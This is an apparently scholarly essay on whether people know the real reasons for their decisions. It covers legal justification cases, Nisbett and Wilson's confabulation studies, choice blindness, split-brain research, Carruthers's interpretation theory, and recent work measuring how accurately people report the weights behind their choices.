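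The US Supreme Court considered an even stronger justification in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). A newspaper company had dismissed a 62-year-old woman, who sued for age discrimination. During the case, the company learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Court held that this did not clear the company, because it could not have acted on something it did not know. The discovery could reduce what she was entitled to without changing why she had lost her job. Likewise, the forged reference cannot explain the manager's decision, because the manager learned of it only afterwards.

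To show that his lack of budget experience was a pretext, the man could look for younger applicants who had never managed a budget either but whom the manager interviewed. Such evidence would make it less likely that this was her reason, but it would not weaken her justification, because budget experience would still be just as useful in the job.

Babic and colleagues allow that people may want to keep Tom's race out of the decision, whatever the consequences. But normative reasons can't settle whether race did affect the decision, because that depends on how the program produced its output. For example, a program deciding which of two patients gets the only available kidney might score each by the years of life that a transplant would add, but deduct three from Tom's score because he is black.

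| | Tom | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life a transplant would add | 10 | 8 |
| Deduction for race | 3 | 0 |
| Program's score | 7 | 8 |
| Years already spent waiting | 2 | 5 |

The program gives the kidney to Sam rather than Tom. If Tom complains, the hospital can point out that Sam has waited longer, which is true and a respectable reason to put him first. If Tom had been white, the program would have given him the kidney, and the hospital could have defended that too, because Tom had more to gain from it. The hospital therefore has a good justification whichever of them the program chooses.

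Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification may have to cover the procedure as well as the outcome, and that nobody could justify this procedure. They also say that people who switch criteria partway through should admit it and explain why. If the hospital had to commit to waiting time in advance, much as the *Chenery* rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave first, it would soon meet a patient whom the program had ranked differently. This would make it harder to hide a forbidden ground. But nobody can justify a procedure without knowing what it is, at least well enough to say whether race affected the result.

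The hospital can start by changing only the race in Tom's file and running the program again. If his score rises from 7 to 10, he was denied the kidney because of his race. If it stays at 7, his race may still be affecting the score through his address or surname, and the hospital will have to vary those too.

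## Experiments in which people give the wrong reasons

To test whether a detail affects people's decisions, psychologists give two groups the same task with that detail changed for one group. They can't rerun one person's decision, as the hospital can with its program, because the person would remember the first time. They compare how the groups behave and ask people what influenced them. If the detail made a difference and nobody mentions it, some of them have missed a cause of their own behaviour.

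Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, added several of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. The paper is one of the most cited on introspection, and critics still dispute its experiments and conclusion.

### Stockings, detergents and two cords

In the best-known of the studies, the researchers presented their experiment as a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have influenced them, almost all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood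 the question or were talking to a madman. The researchers found the effect of position unexpectedly, while trying without success to sway people with the smell of the garments.

In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to bring other words to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

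The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. They quickly found some ways to do it, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Most people missed the solution of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how, they told him it had just dawned on them. One participant, a psychology professor, described thinking of someone swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees.

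After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants mentioned the moving cord. Even they may not have remembered what helped them. For some people, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in this group said that the twirling weight had helped and that the moving cord had not.

People also cite influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. On average, they found the scene as moving as the other students did, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving.

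In another study, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other, and most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said that these traits had made them dislike him. The manager could make the same mistake about the creased shirt. If she later admits that it put her off, she may have noticed the creases only because she already disliked the man.

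### Common theories applied to oneself

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people can't observe why they did something, they judge how plausible it is that a given thing would have influenced them, using ideas about cause and effect that they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the guests didn't include people he strongly disliked.

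On this theory, people are right about their reasons when the common explanation happens to fit the case. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a hiring decision. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic qualifications, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people who had not seen a file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements.

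The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were almost perfectly accurate about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everybody knows that good qualifications are supposed to count. But observers who had not made the judgement were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other qualities, the readers' reports had little to do with what had influenced them but still agreed closely with the observers' guesses.

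Nisbett and Wilson drew a useful standard from this: a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the general situation. A correct report is not enough, since a bystander could have guessed the reason of Gascón's thirsty buyer. The experiment is weaker evidence about any single reader. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so a woman who knew exactly how the spilled coffee had affected her would not show up in the results.

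In their 1978 reply, *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, Smith and Miller questioned whether the experimenters' own explanations were right. In one experiment, people with insomnia took a dummy pill they believed would make them alert. They reported falling asleep 28 per cent sooner than usual, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. But nearly all of them insisted they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people are unaware of their own inferences. Smith and Miller pointed out that this interpretation also protects the experimenters' theory, since perhaps the participants never made the inference and the theory was wrong.

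Nisbett and Wilson could partly answer this by saying that something about the pill and the instructions made the difference, whatever went on in people's heads, and the participants didn't mention it. A harder objection to answer, from the reply's abstract as reproduced on PhilArchive, is that they stated their position in a way that nothing could refute. If a person's report is wrong, they can say that she lacked access. If it is right, they can say that she applied a common theory. If she does better than observers, they can say that she had private information, such as what she was paying attention to or how she usually reacts to strangers who slap her on the back. Requiring people to do better than observers gives the claim some content, but only if Nisbett and Wilson say in advance how much private information an observer should have.

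Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Studies chosen that way can show that people make such mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are in ordinary life. The selection mostly didn't work as intended, though, because most of the things the researchers expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. In general, their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

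### How many shoppers were wrong

Evidence that position influenced a group does not show which people in it were influenced. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the percentage of choices that each pair of stockings received, taken from a 1978 paper by Wilson and Nisbett. If position had made no difference, each pair should have attracted about a quarter of the choices.

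| | Left-most | Second | Third | Right-most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose this pair | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% | 100% |
| Expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Could have chosen it anyway | 12% | 17% | 25% | 25% | 79% |
| Must have switched to it because of position | 0% | 0% | 6% | 15% | 21% |

Of every 40 people who chose the right-most pair, 25 could have chosen it even if position had no influence. If so, most of the people who chose that pair were right to deny that position had influenced them. Across the whole group, position may have changed the choices of as few as 21 people in every 100. Virtually everyone denied its influence, so perhaps a fifth of them were wrong.

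But 21 per cent is the minimum share of shoppers whom position affected. It may have made every shopper slightly more likely to choose stockings further to the right, and then every denial would be wrong. The percentages would be the same in either case, so asking more people wouldn't show which was true. The researchers would have to test each shopper repeatedly with the stockings in different places, and see whether those who denied an effect were the ones who showed none.

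The same problem affects the study of word pairs. If 20 per cent of the students said "Tide" after learning "ocean–moon", and 10 per cent would have said it anyway, half of those who said it were right not to credit the pair. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. To allow for those who would have given the same answer anyway, they divided the number who reported an influence on each target word by an estimate of the number actually influenced. If the students had known which of their answers the pairs had influenced, the result should have been close to 100 per cent, but it ranged from 0 for some words to 244 per cent for others. This is better evidence of ignorance than the stocking study provides, but the measure is rough, because 10 per cent of 81 students is only eight people, and dividing by so small a number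 can easily give extreme results.

Even the shoppers whom position influenced may have had some excuse for denying it. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on unconscious influences to explain decisions. In their view, the question about position may have missed the immediate cause of the choice. A shopper could have worked from left to right, preferring each new pair if it was as good as the last. She would then usually choose the rightmost pair, but only because she looked at it last. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar habit of shopping around before choosing.

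Later work also suggests that the effect of position often reflects some other factor, such as which hand people use. In an experiment that Nakajima and colleagues describe, people took goods from the shelves of a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff, which led them to reach with one hand or the other. Those using their right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63 per cent from the left-most. The effect also varies with the setting. Supermarket shoppers in California tended to take goods from the middle of a row, while shoppers in Japan took slightly more from the right. In *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) found the preference for the right-most item in only one spatial arrangement. They also found that people could predict it, given enough help in imagining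 the situation, so it may not be as far outside ordinary understanding as Nisbett and Wilson thought.

If shoppers did follow a rule about the next pair, they didn't report that either. They said they had chosen the best pair. This can't have been true, since the stockings were identical, but it may still have been their motivating reason. Perhaps the last pair felt slightly softer to a shopper because she handled it last, and she chose it for its softness. Like Othello, she would have acted on something false, and the pair's position would be only an explanatory reason. The study doesn't test whether this happened, because the researchers varied only what lay on the table and had no independent measure of what the shoppers took as their reasons.

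*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy*, similarly argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs, hesitated over the third and chose the fourth, without knowing what made her choose it. The article also says sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did. This is a good defence of introspection, but it gives less support to the explanations people give. The manager's colleague is asking why she made the decision, not what it was like to decide. On Davidson's view, at least, her answer is a claim about what produced the decision, and knowing the process through introspection doesn't make that claim true.

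The weaknesses of the older studies do not show that people usually know what influenced them. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that such studies are only as good as their measures of awareness, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. They also think the mind's structure makes gaps likely between what affects a decision and what a person can report about it.

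### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

A better experiment would record what each person chose and then ask them to explain a choice they hadn't made. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then showed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On some of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs, so that participants were looking at the face they had rejected.

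In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report that participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps in which a face they had chosen was replaced with one they had rejected, even counting swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred the rejected face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

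The photograph experiment avoids the difficulty with the stockings, because the experimenter knows what each person chose and doesn't have to infer it from a group. If a participant says she chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman she originally chose wore none, the participant's reason is wrong. But a participant who says "nice eyes" while holding the wrong photograph may still be giving the real reason for the original choice, because that reason could apply to either woman.

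Johansson and colleagues then looked for signs that people were making up their reasons. In a new experiment, 80 people each saw 15 pairs of faces and had four seconds to choose one face from each. They gave reasons for six of their choices, but in three of these the experimenter had swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps. Removing the noticed swaps and some faulty recordings left 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. One participant praised a face she had not chosen for looking "soft and receptive" and having "a generous nose".

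People's explanations of choices they hadn't made were nearly indistinguishable from their explanations of real choices. The researchers looked for signs that people hesitated more or had less to say about a choice they hadn't made, counting pauses, laughter, expressions such as "I suppose", and words for particular features, among other things. They also encouraged half of the participants to talk for a full minute, in case invented reasons ran out. In these longer answers, people explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns (8.9 per cent of words against 7.8) and slightly more positive adjectives (4.7 per cent against 3.7). But the researchers made 47 such comparisons, of which about two should reach the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, and neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment.

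The comparison shows that a listener can't rely on fluency, detail or confidence to tell a true account of a choice from a false one. The participants don't seem to have had a reliable inner signal either, or they would have hesitated more over the swapped faces. The experiment doesn't establish that people also make up their reasons for real choices, because accurate and mistaken accounts may use the same kinds of words, and anyone looking at a photograph can find something to admire in it.

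Some of the failures may also reflect poor memory. Four seconds spent on two strangers leaves little to remember, and few people have much at stake in which of them they prefer. A participant could have known exactly why she pointed to the left-hand face and have lost hold of it by the time the photograph reached her. The results are more worrying for accounts people give later, since those depend on memory anyway, than for the claim that people know their reasons at the moment they choose. (In other experiments, participants have gone on to prefer the face they were tricked into defending.)

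Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies did not show that people could never report their mental processes accurately. To show that, researchers would have to interrupt a process as it happened, warn people to pay attention to it, or coach them in how to introspect. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried something close to coaching. They repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. In this kind of interview, the interviewer directs people back to a particular moment, asks what they saw and did, and discourages general explanations. With this help, participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of cases, compared with roughly a quarter in the Swedish experiments.

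The participants could therefore still access much of what they seemed to have lost. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware through particular mental acts. The first claim agrees with Nisbett and Wilson, while the second would be a large correction to the common reading of their paper. It also suggests that asking only "why?" is a bad way to find out how people decided, because it prompts them to justify the decision when they could have described how they made it.

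Someone can notice a swap and still be wrong about why she made her choice. Suppose the interview helps her remember that she felt drawn to a woman with short hair. She will object when she gets a photograph of a woman with long hair. But she may still think the hair attracted her when it was really the woman's resemblance to an old friend. The interview helped people remember what they had chosen, and perhaps what choosing had been like. To check whether it also helped them identify the right causes, the experimenters would have needed to vary something about the faces and see whether people mentioned it in their guided accounts.

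### The shovel and the chicken shed

In one famous case, the experimenters knew what had caused a man's action and knew that the part of his brain controlling speech had no information about that cause. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives what appears on the opposite side of the person's view and mostly controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s the American neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed one such patient, known as P.S., a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set.

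Surgery had cut the connection between the two halves of P.S.'s brain. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to the left half, which produced his speech, and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to choose related pictures. P.S. pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the left half of his brain had not seen any snow. When Gazzaniga asked why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. replied at once that the claw belonged with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of what a person does from whatever information it has.

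P.S.'s answer about the shovel is one of the clearest known examples of confabulation. Because a surgeon had cut the connection that would normally have carried the relevant information, he could only interpret his left hand's action as an observer would. He gave a sensible answer and had no sense that he was guessing. The case shows that people can give a sincere, fluent reason without access to the cause, but not how often they do so when the two halves of their brains are connected.

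Evidence from moral judgement is more ambiguous. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and come to no harm. Most of the students thought this was wrong, and many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the danger of having children with genetic defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often dropped the reason but still said it was wrong, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it to show that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

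His critics doubt that the students had run out of reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people don't believe the siblings will escape harm, whatever the story says. Someone who thinks the secret will eventually damage the relationship has a reason for her verdict, and an interviewer can't remove it by telling her to assume otherwise. Others have pointed out that an act can be wrong because it was reckless, even if it turned out well.

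The students who admitted defeat also did the opposite of confabulating, since they said they had no explanation when they could have invented another. Losing an argument about a reason doesn't show that the reason had no influence. If a student condemned the siblings because she was thinking about genetic defects and had overlooked the contraception, her reason was bad, but it was still her real reason, much as O'Brien's overheated person really did open the window to cool the room.

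### Self-knowledge as interpretation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built the most developed theory on findings like these. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people never have direct access to their own judgements, decisions and intentions. In his view, they know these thoughts by interpretation, with the same mental ability they use to work out what other people think.

Carruthers thinks that people are directly aware of what they perceive, imagine and feel, including the words they say silently to themselves. But he treats these as evidence about a thought, not as the thought itself. If the sentence "he's never managed a budget" runs through the manager's head during the interview, she still has to interpret it. It might express her reason for rejecting the man or a worry she had already dismissed, or it might repeat something her colleague said at lunch. She normally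 interprets it so fast that she doesn't notice doing so, which is why she feels as if she simply knows what she was thinking.

Carruthers's theory goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who accepted that people have direct knowledge of many of their thoughts and plans and denied only that they could observe the processes behind them. As well as explaining mistakes, the theory explains why the manager can usually say more about her reasons than her colleague can, because she has heard her own inner speech. On this theory, the guided interview could have worked by helping participants recover images and feelings that gave them more to interpret. P.S. gave the wrong reasons because the speaking half of his brain interpreted his behaviour without the relevant evidence.

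The main rival to this theory holds that people usually know their own thoughts directly, and fall back on interpretation only when direct access fails, as it did for P.S. Both theories predict mistakes, so mistakes alone can't show which is right. Carruthers replies that people can't themselves tell when they have switched methods, and that nobody has explained what would make them switch. He adds that people make mistakes just where the evidence would mislead an interpreter, as they would if they always relied on interpretation.

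Carruthers's argument is strong if the pattern of errors is as neat as he says, but most of the experiments put people in situations where any reason they gave was likely to be wrong. They are weak evidence about a manager who has spent an hour thinking about budgets before she turns someone down. To refute Carruthers, she would have to report her reasons more accurately than an observer who had seen everything she saw and heard everything she said to herself, and no experimenter has yet been able to provide such an observer.

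## Experiments in which people report their choices accurately

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can usually report that she found 7 times 45 is 315, then added 450. But she can't say how she knew that 3 plus 4 is 7, because the answer just came to her. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, used examples like these to work out when psychologists can rely on what people say about their own thinking.

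On their theory, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few items, and she can report it while it is there. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and she may or may not be able to recall it later. But people recognise faces, recall familiar facts and carry out practised skills without attending to the steps, and only the result enters short-term memory. If an experimenter asks how they did it, they have no memory of the steps, so they have to infer an answer.

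### Asking what and asking why

The theory predicts that people give their best reports when they think aloud as they work, because they only have to put into words what they are already attending to. This shouldn't change how they think, though it may slow them down. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as people who worked silently, but took about 50 per cent longer.

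But people who were told to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, solved it in fewer moves. Ericsson and Simon's explanation is that people don't normally have such reasons in mind, so they have to do extra thinking to produce them.

If a colleague asks the manager what she is thinking as she puts down the man's application, some of her thoughts are still in short-term memory and can help her retrieve earlier ones. By Tuesday she has to rely on long-term memory, and if she has read forty similar applications, she may recall a thought she had about another applicant.

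The wording of the question matters too. "What went through your mind when you read his application?" prompts her to remember. She can answer "Why did you turn him down?" without remembering anything, by thinking of a good reason. "Was it the budgets?" is worse, because she only has to say yes. Ericsson and Simon also distrusted general questions asked at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because they encourage people to theorise. Their advice fits the success of the guided interviews about swapped photographs, in which the interviewer asked people to recall a particular moment.

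Under good conditions, people's reports can match their behaviour almost perfectly. In one card-sorting experiment, people gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But these tasks had explicit rules, and it is easy to follow a rule one has just stated. The results are weak evidence of how well people know why they prefer one flat or applicant to another.

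Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments broke these conditions. The experimenters often asked too late, or asked for something that had never been in anyone's memory. Students who had read about the messy crib, for instance, had to say how the scene would have affected them without it. Ericsson and Simon also noticed a neglected detail in Maier's experiment with the two cords. Everyone who described finding the solution in steps mentioned his hint. The people who didn't mention it had all found the solution at once.

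This reply doesn't show that the shoppers were right to deny that position had influenced them. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, they couldn't have reported its influence if they never attended to position. The theory would be true by definition if "attended to" just meant "reported correctly afterwards", but it makes predictions that experimenters can check separately, such as that practice makes people worse at reporting how they do something. People who kept rehearsing a list of word pairs after learning it were less likely than others to report using linking words to remember the pairs.

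### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's reports about their preferences in five studies with 1,144 participants. In three studies, people made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for the films. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had counted in their choices.

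To check these reports, the researchers estimated how much each attribute had actually counted by finding the set of weights that best accounted for each person's choices. Suppose that homes differ only in size and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1, and that Nadia makes four choices. Home A is always larger and home B is always quieter. The last three columns show what she would choose under three different sets of weights.

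| A's lead in size | B's lead in quiet | Nadia's choice | If only size counts | If both count equally | If size counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | A | A | A | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | A | A | B | A |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | B | A | B | B |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | A | A | B | A |

Only the last column matches all four choices, so weights of 0.8 for size and 0.4 for quiet fit her better than equal weights or a weight for size alone. Real people are less consistent, so the method treats each choice as a matter of probability:

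P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × [0.8 × A's lead in size − 0.4 × B's lead in quiet]))

The number k measures how consistently she follows her weights. If k is 5, she would choose A about 86 per cent of the time in the first pair, where it is clearly better for her, but only 60 per cent of the time in the second. A computer searches for the weights and the value of k that make her actual choices most probable. When Morris and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated choosers with known weights, it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

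If Nadia says size mattered to her about twice as much as quiet, her report agrees with her fitted weights. The researchers used nine attributes and measured agreement by the correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted ones.

They also asked people how they made their choices. Some people weigh everything up, as Nadia does, but others take shortcuts. They may base every choice on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts combine to give six possible methods.

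| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations were higher than experts had expected. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

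Participants identified their methods correctly two to three times as often as they would have by guessing at random among the six. But across the studies, 40 per cent of people weighed everything up, so someone who gave that answer for everybody would have been right about as often as the participants were. The experts also predicted this result correctly, at 36 per cent for the homes. Participants did know something about their methods, since those who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. Even so, they knew much more about what had mattered to them than about how they had combined those things.

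### Paid observers

Nadia could give an accurate report without introspection if she noticed that she kept choosing the larger home, or assumed that, like most people, she cares about size. So the researchers also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test, comparing people's reports with observers' reports.

In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues matched each of 421 new participants with someone who had already made the choices. The observer saw the same pairs of homes or films, waited seven seconds, then learned which one the other person had chosen and had to click on it. After all 100 choices, the observer reported the other person's weights and method, and earned more money for a more accurate report, a bonus that the people who made the choices had not received.

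They were still more accurate than the observers. For homes, their average correlation was 0.80, against about 0.63 for the observers. For films, it was 0.57, against about 0.32. They were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the correct method.

The observers' scores show how accurate a person can be by watching choices and knowing what people generally want. For homes, the observers achieved most of the accuracy of the people who chose. The remaining difference is evidence of privileged access, because the people who chose must have used something the observers lacked. The payments make it harder to attribute that difference to a lack of effort by the observers.

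It is less certain what people based their reports on. They might have remembered weighing size against quiet, which is what most people would mean by introspection. Or they might have relied on private background knowledge, such as a memory of hating a small flat, without consulting the choices they had just made. Morris and colleagues think background knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the other person. The second result is weak evidence, since two women of the same age in the same city can feel differently about small flats.

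Participants could also have arrived at their reports by making the choice again. Someone who has forgotten how much quiet mattered can imagine a quiet home and a noisy one, notice how strongly she prefers the first, and report that. Ericsson and Simon listed this as one way in which people answer general questions about what they did. In most of the studies, the researchers asked participants to do part of this. To find out whether a person counted an attribute for or against an option, they had her imagine two options that differed only in that attribute and say which she would have preferred. This would still be a kind of privileged access, because an observer can't consult someone else's preferences in this way, but it would fail whenever her preferences had changed since she made the choice.

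Carruthers can accept the result too, since the observers couldn't hear the other person's inner speech. This dispute matters less to the manager's colleague than the result does. If he wants to know which criteria she generally applies, her own account is more reliable than his reading of her record.

### What the task left out

The researchers made the task easier in several ways. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. They made everyone wait seven seconds before each choice. They also dropped about a fifth of the people who chose, including those who failed comprehension questions or admitted to paying little attention.

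About half of the people who chose between homes used a single attribute, and most of them could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The averages fall only slightly without these people. Still, the task may have encouraged that strategy. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argued that older studies with more than 100 choices tired people and pushed them towards relying on one attribute at a time. Their method needs only 14 choices, each among three houses with six attributes.

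A more serious limitation is that participants could see the nine attributes throughout, and the fitted weights covered only those attributes. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80 per cent of the time, but if some of the remaining participants slightly preferred whichever home was on the right, the study could not have detected their failure to report it. The stocking study tested whether people would notice an influence they had no reason to think of, whereas Morris and colleagues tested whether people could tell how much each item on a list had influenced them. The results don't conflict, because people can be good at judging listed influences and still miss ones they wouldn't think of.

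The weights also describe 100 choices taken together, so they don't show why Nadia turned down one particular home. The manager's ten old applications have the same limitation, but the weights are better evidence about causes because the researchers controlled how the attributes varied.

### Which decisions people can explain

People report their reasons most accurately when they could see those reasons in words or numbers as they chose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out that a person who says she chose an answer because it was helpful may be accurately reporting her impression without knowing which features made it seem helpful. This problem couldn't arise in the film study, because the table gave every plot a rating. Someone who had watched two films and preferred the one with the better plot could correctly report that the plot mattered to her but be mistaken about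 what made it seem better.

People also report their choices more accurately when they have a clear preference. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people may have had little preference between the two faces. One paper on the subject gives this explanation in its title, *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*.

To get accurate reports, researchers have to ask about the choices themselves. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, doctors rated seven considerations as almost equally important, giving each between 13 and 16 per cent of the total. When they chose between hypothetical cases, safety for the fetus accounted for 71 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a doctor can rate everything as important but has to give something up when she chooses. For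 the same reason, answers to a general question about what matters are a poor guide to what decided a case. Morris and colleagues, like Cash and Oppenheimer, asked people how much each attribute had counted in the choices they had just made.

People who weigh fewer considerations don't always report their choices more accurately. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also compared how important people said different features were with how important those features were in a model of the same people's decisions. The gap was smaller among people who used many features and said so, whereas in the study of homes the people who used a single attribute were the most accurate. Accuracy may therefore depend less on how simple a decision was than on whether the person realises how simple it was.

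Some people also report their choices more accurately than others. In the studies of homes and films, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Part of this variation could be noise, since each person's score depends on only nine attributes. But Cash and Oppenheimer tested 239 people twice, a day or two apart, and found their measures of accuracy reliable. They also found that people who knew better how much weight they gave each attribute tended to be more satisfied with their choices.

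Hiring combines favourable and unfavourable conditions. If the manager compares a hundred pairs of applicants on a form with nine headings, she can probably say quite accurately how much budget experience counted. The creased shirt isn't on the form. Morris and colleagues add that in choices about other people, someone may prefer not to know about her own biases, or may know and not want to say. They suggest testing whether people can report an influence they wouldn't expect, by using subtle visual cues that are known to change how people weigh attributes and then asking them what changed. (*Self-Interpretability* (2025) put a similar test to language models, by training them to have new preferences and asking for the weights.)

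## Whether giving a reason changes later choices

Someone who gives the wrong reason for a decision may still act on that reason later. If Cushman is right that people adopt the beliefs and desires they invent to explain their decisions, a person who defends a choice she never made should later make choices that fit her defence. Experiments with swapped choices can test this, because the experimenter records what she originally chose before asking for her reasons.

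### Choosing between the same faces again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked 40 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. Participants explained six of their choices, and for three of these the experimenter had used the card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They rated both faces out of 10, then went through all 15 pairs again without swaps or questions. Finally, they rated every face on its own.

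| First time round | Choices | Chose their original face again |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 120 | 93% |
| Swap | 120 | 57% |
| – of which noticed | 40 | 83% |
| – of which not noticed | 80 | 44% |

After a swap they hadn't noticed, people usually went on to choose the face they had originally turned down. People may be less likely to notice a swap when they have no strong preference, so the fairest comparison includes all swaps, noticed or not. People chose their original face again after 57 per cent of swapped choices, compared with 93 per cent of the others. In the final ratings, people scored the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above it after a swap, mostly because they now liked the rejected face more.

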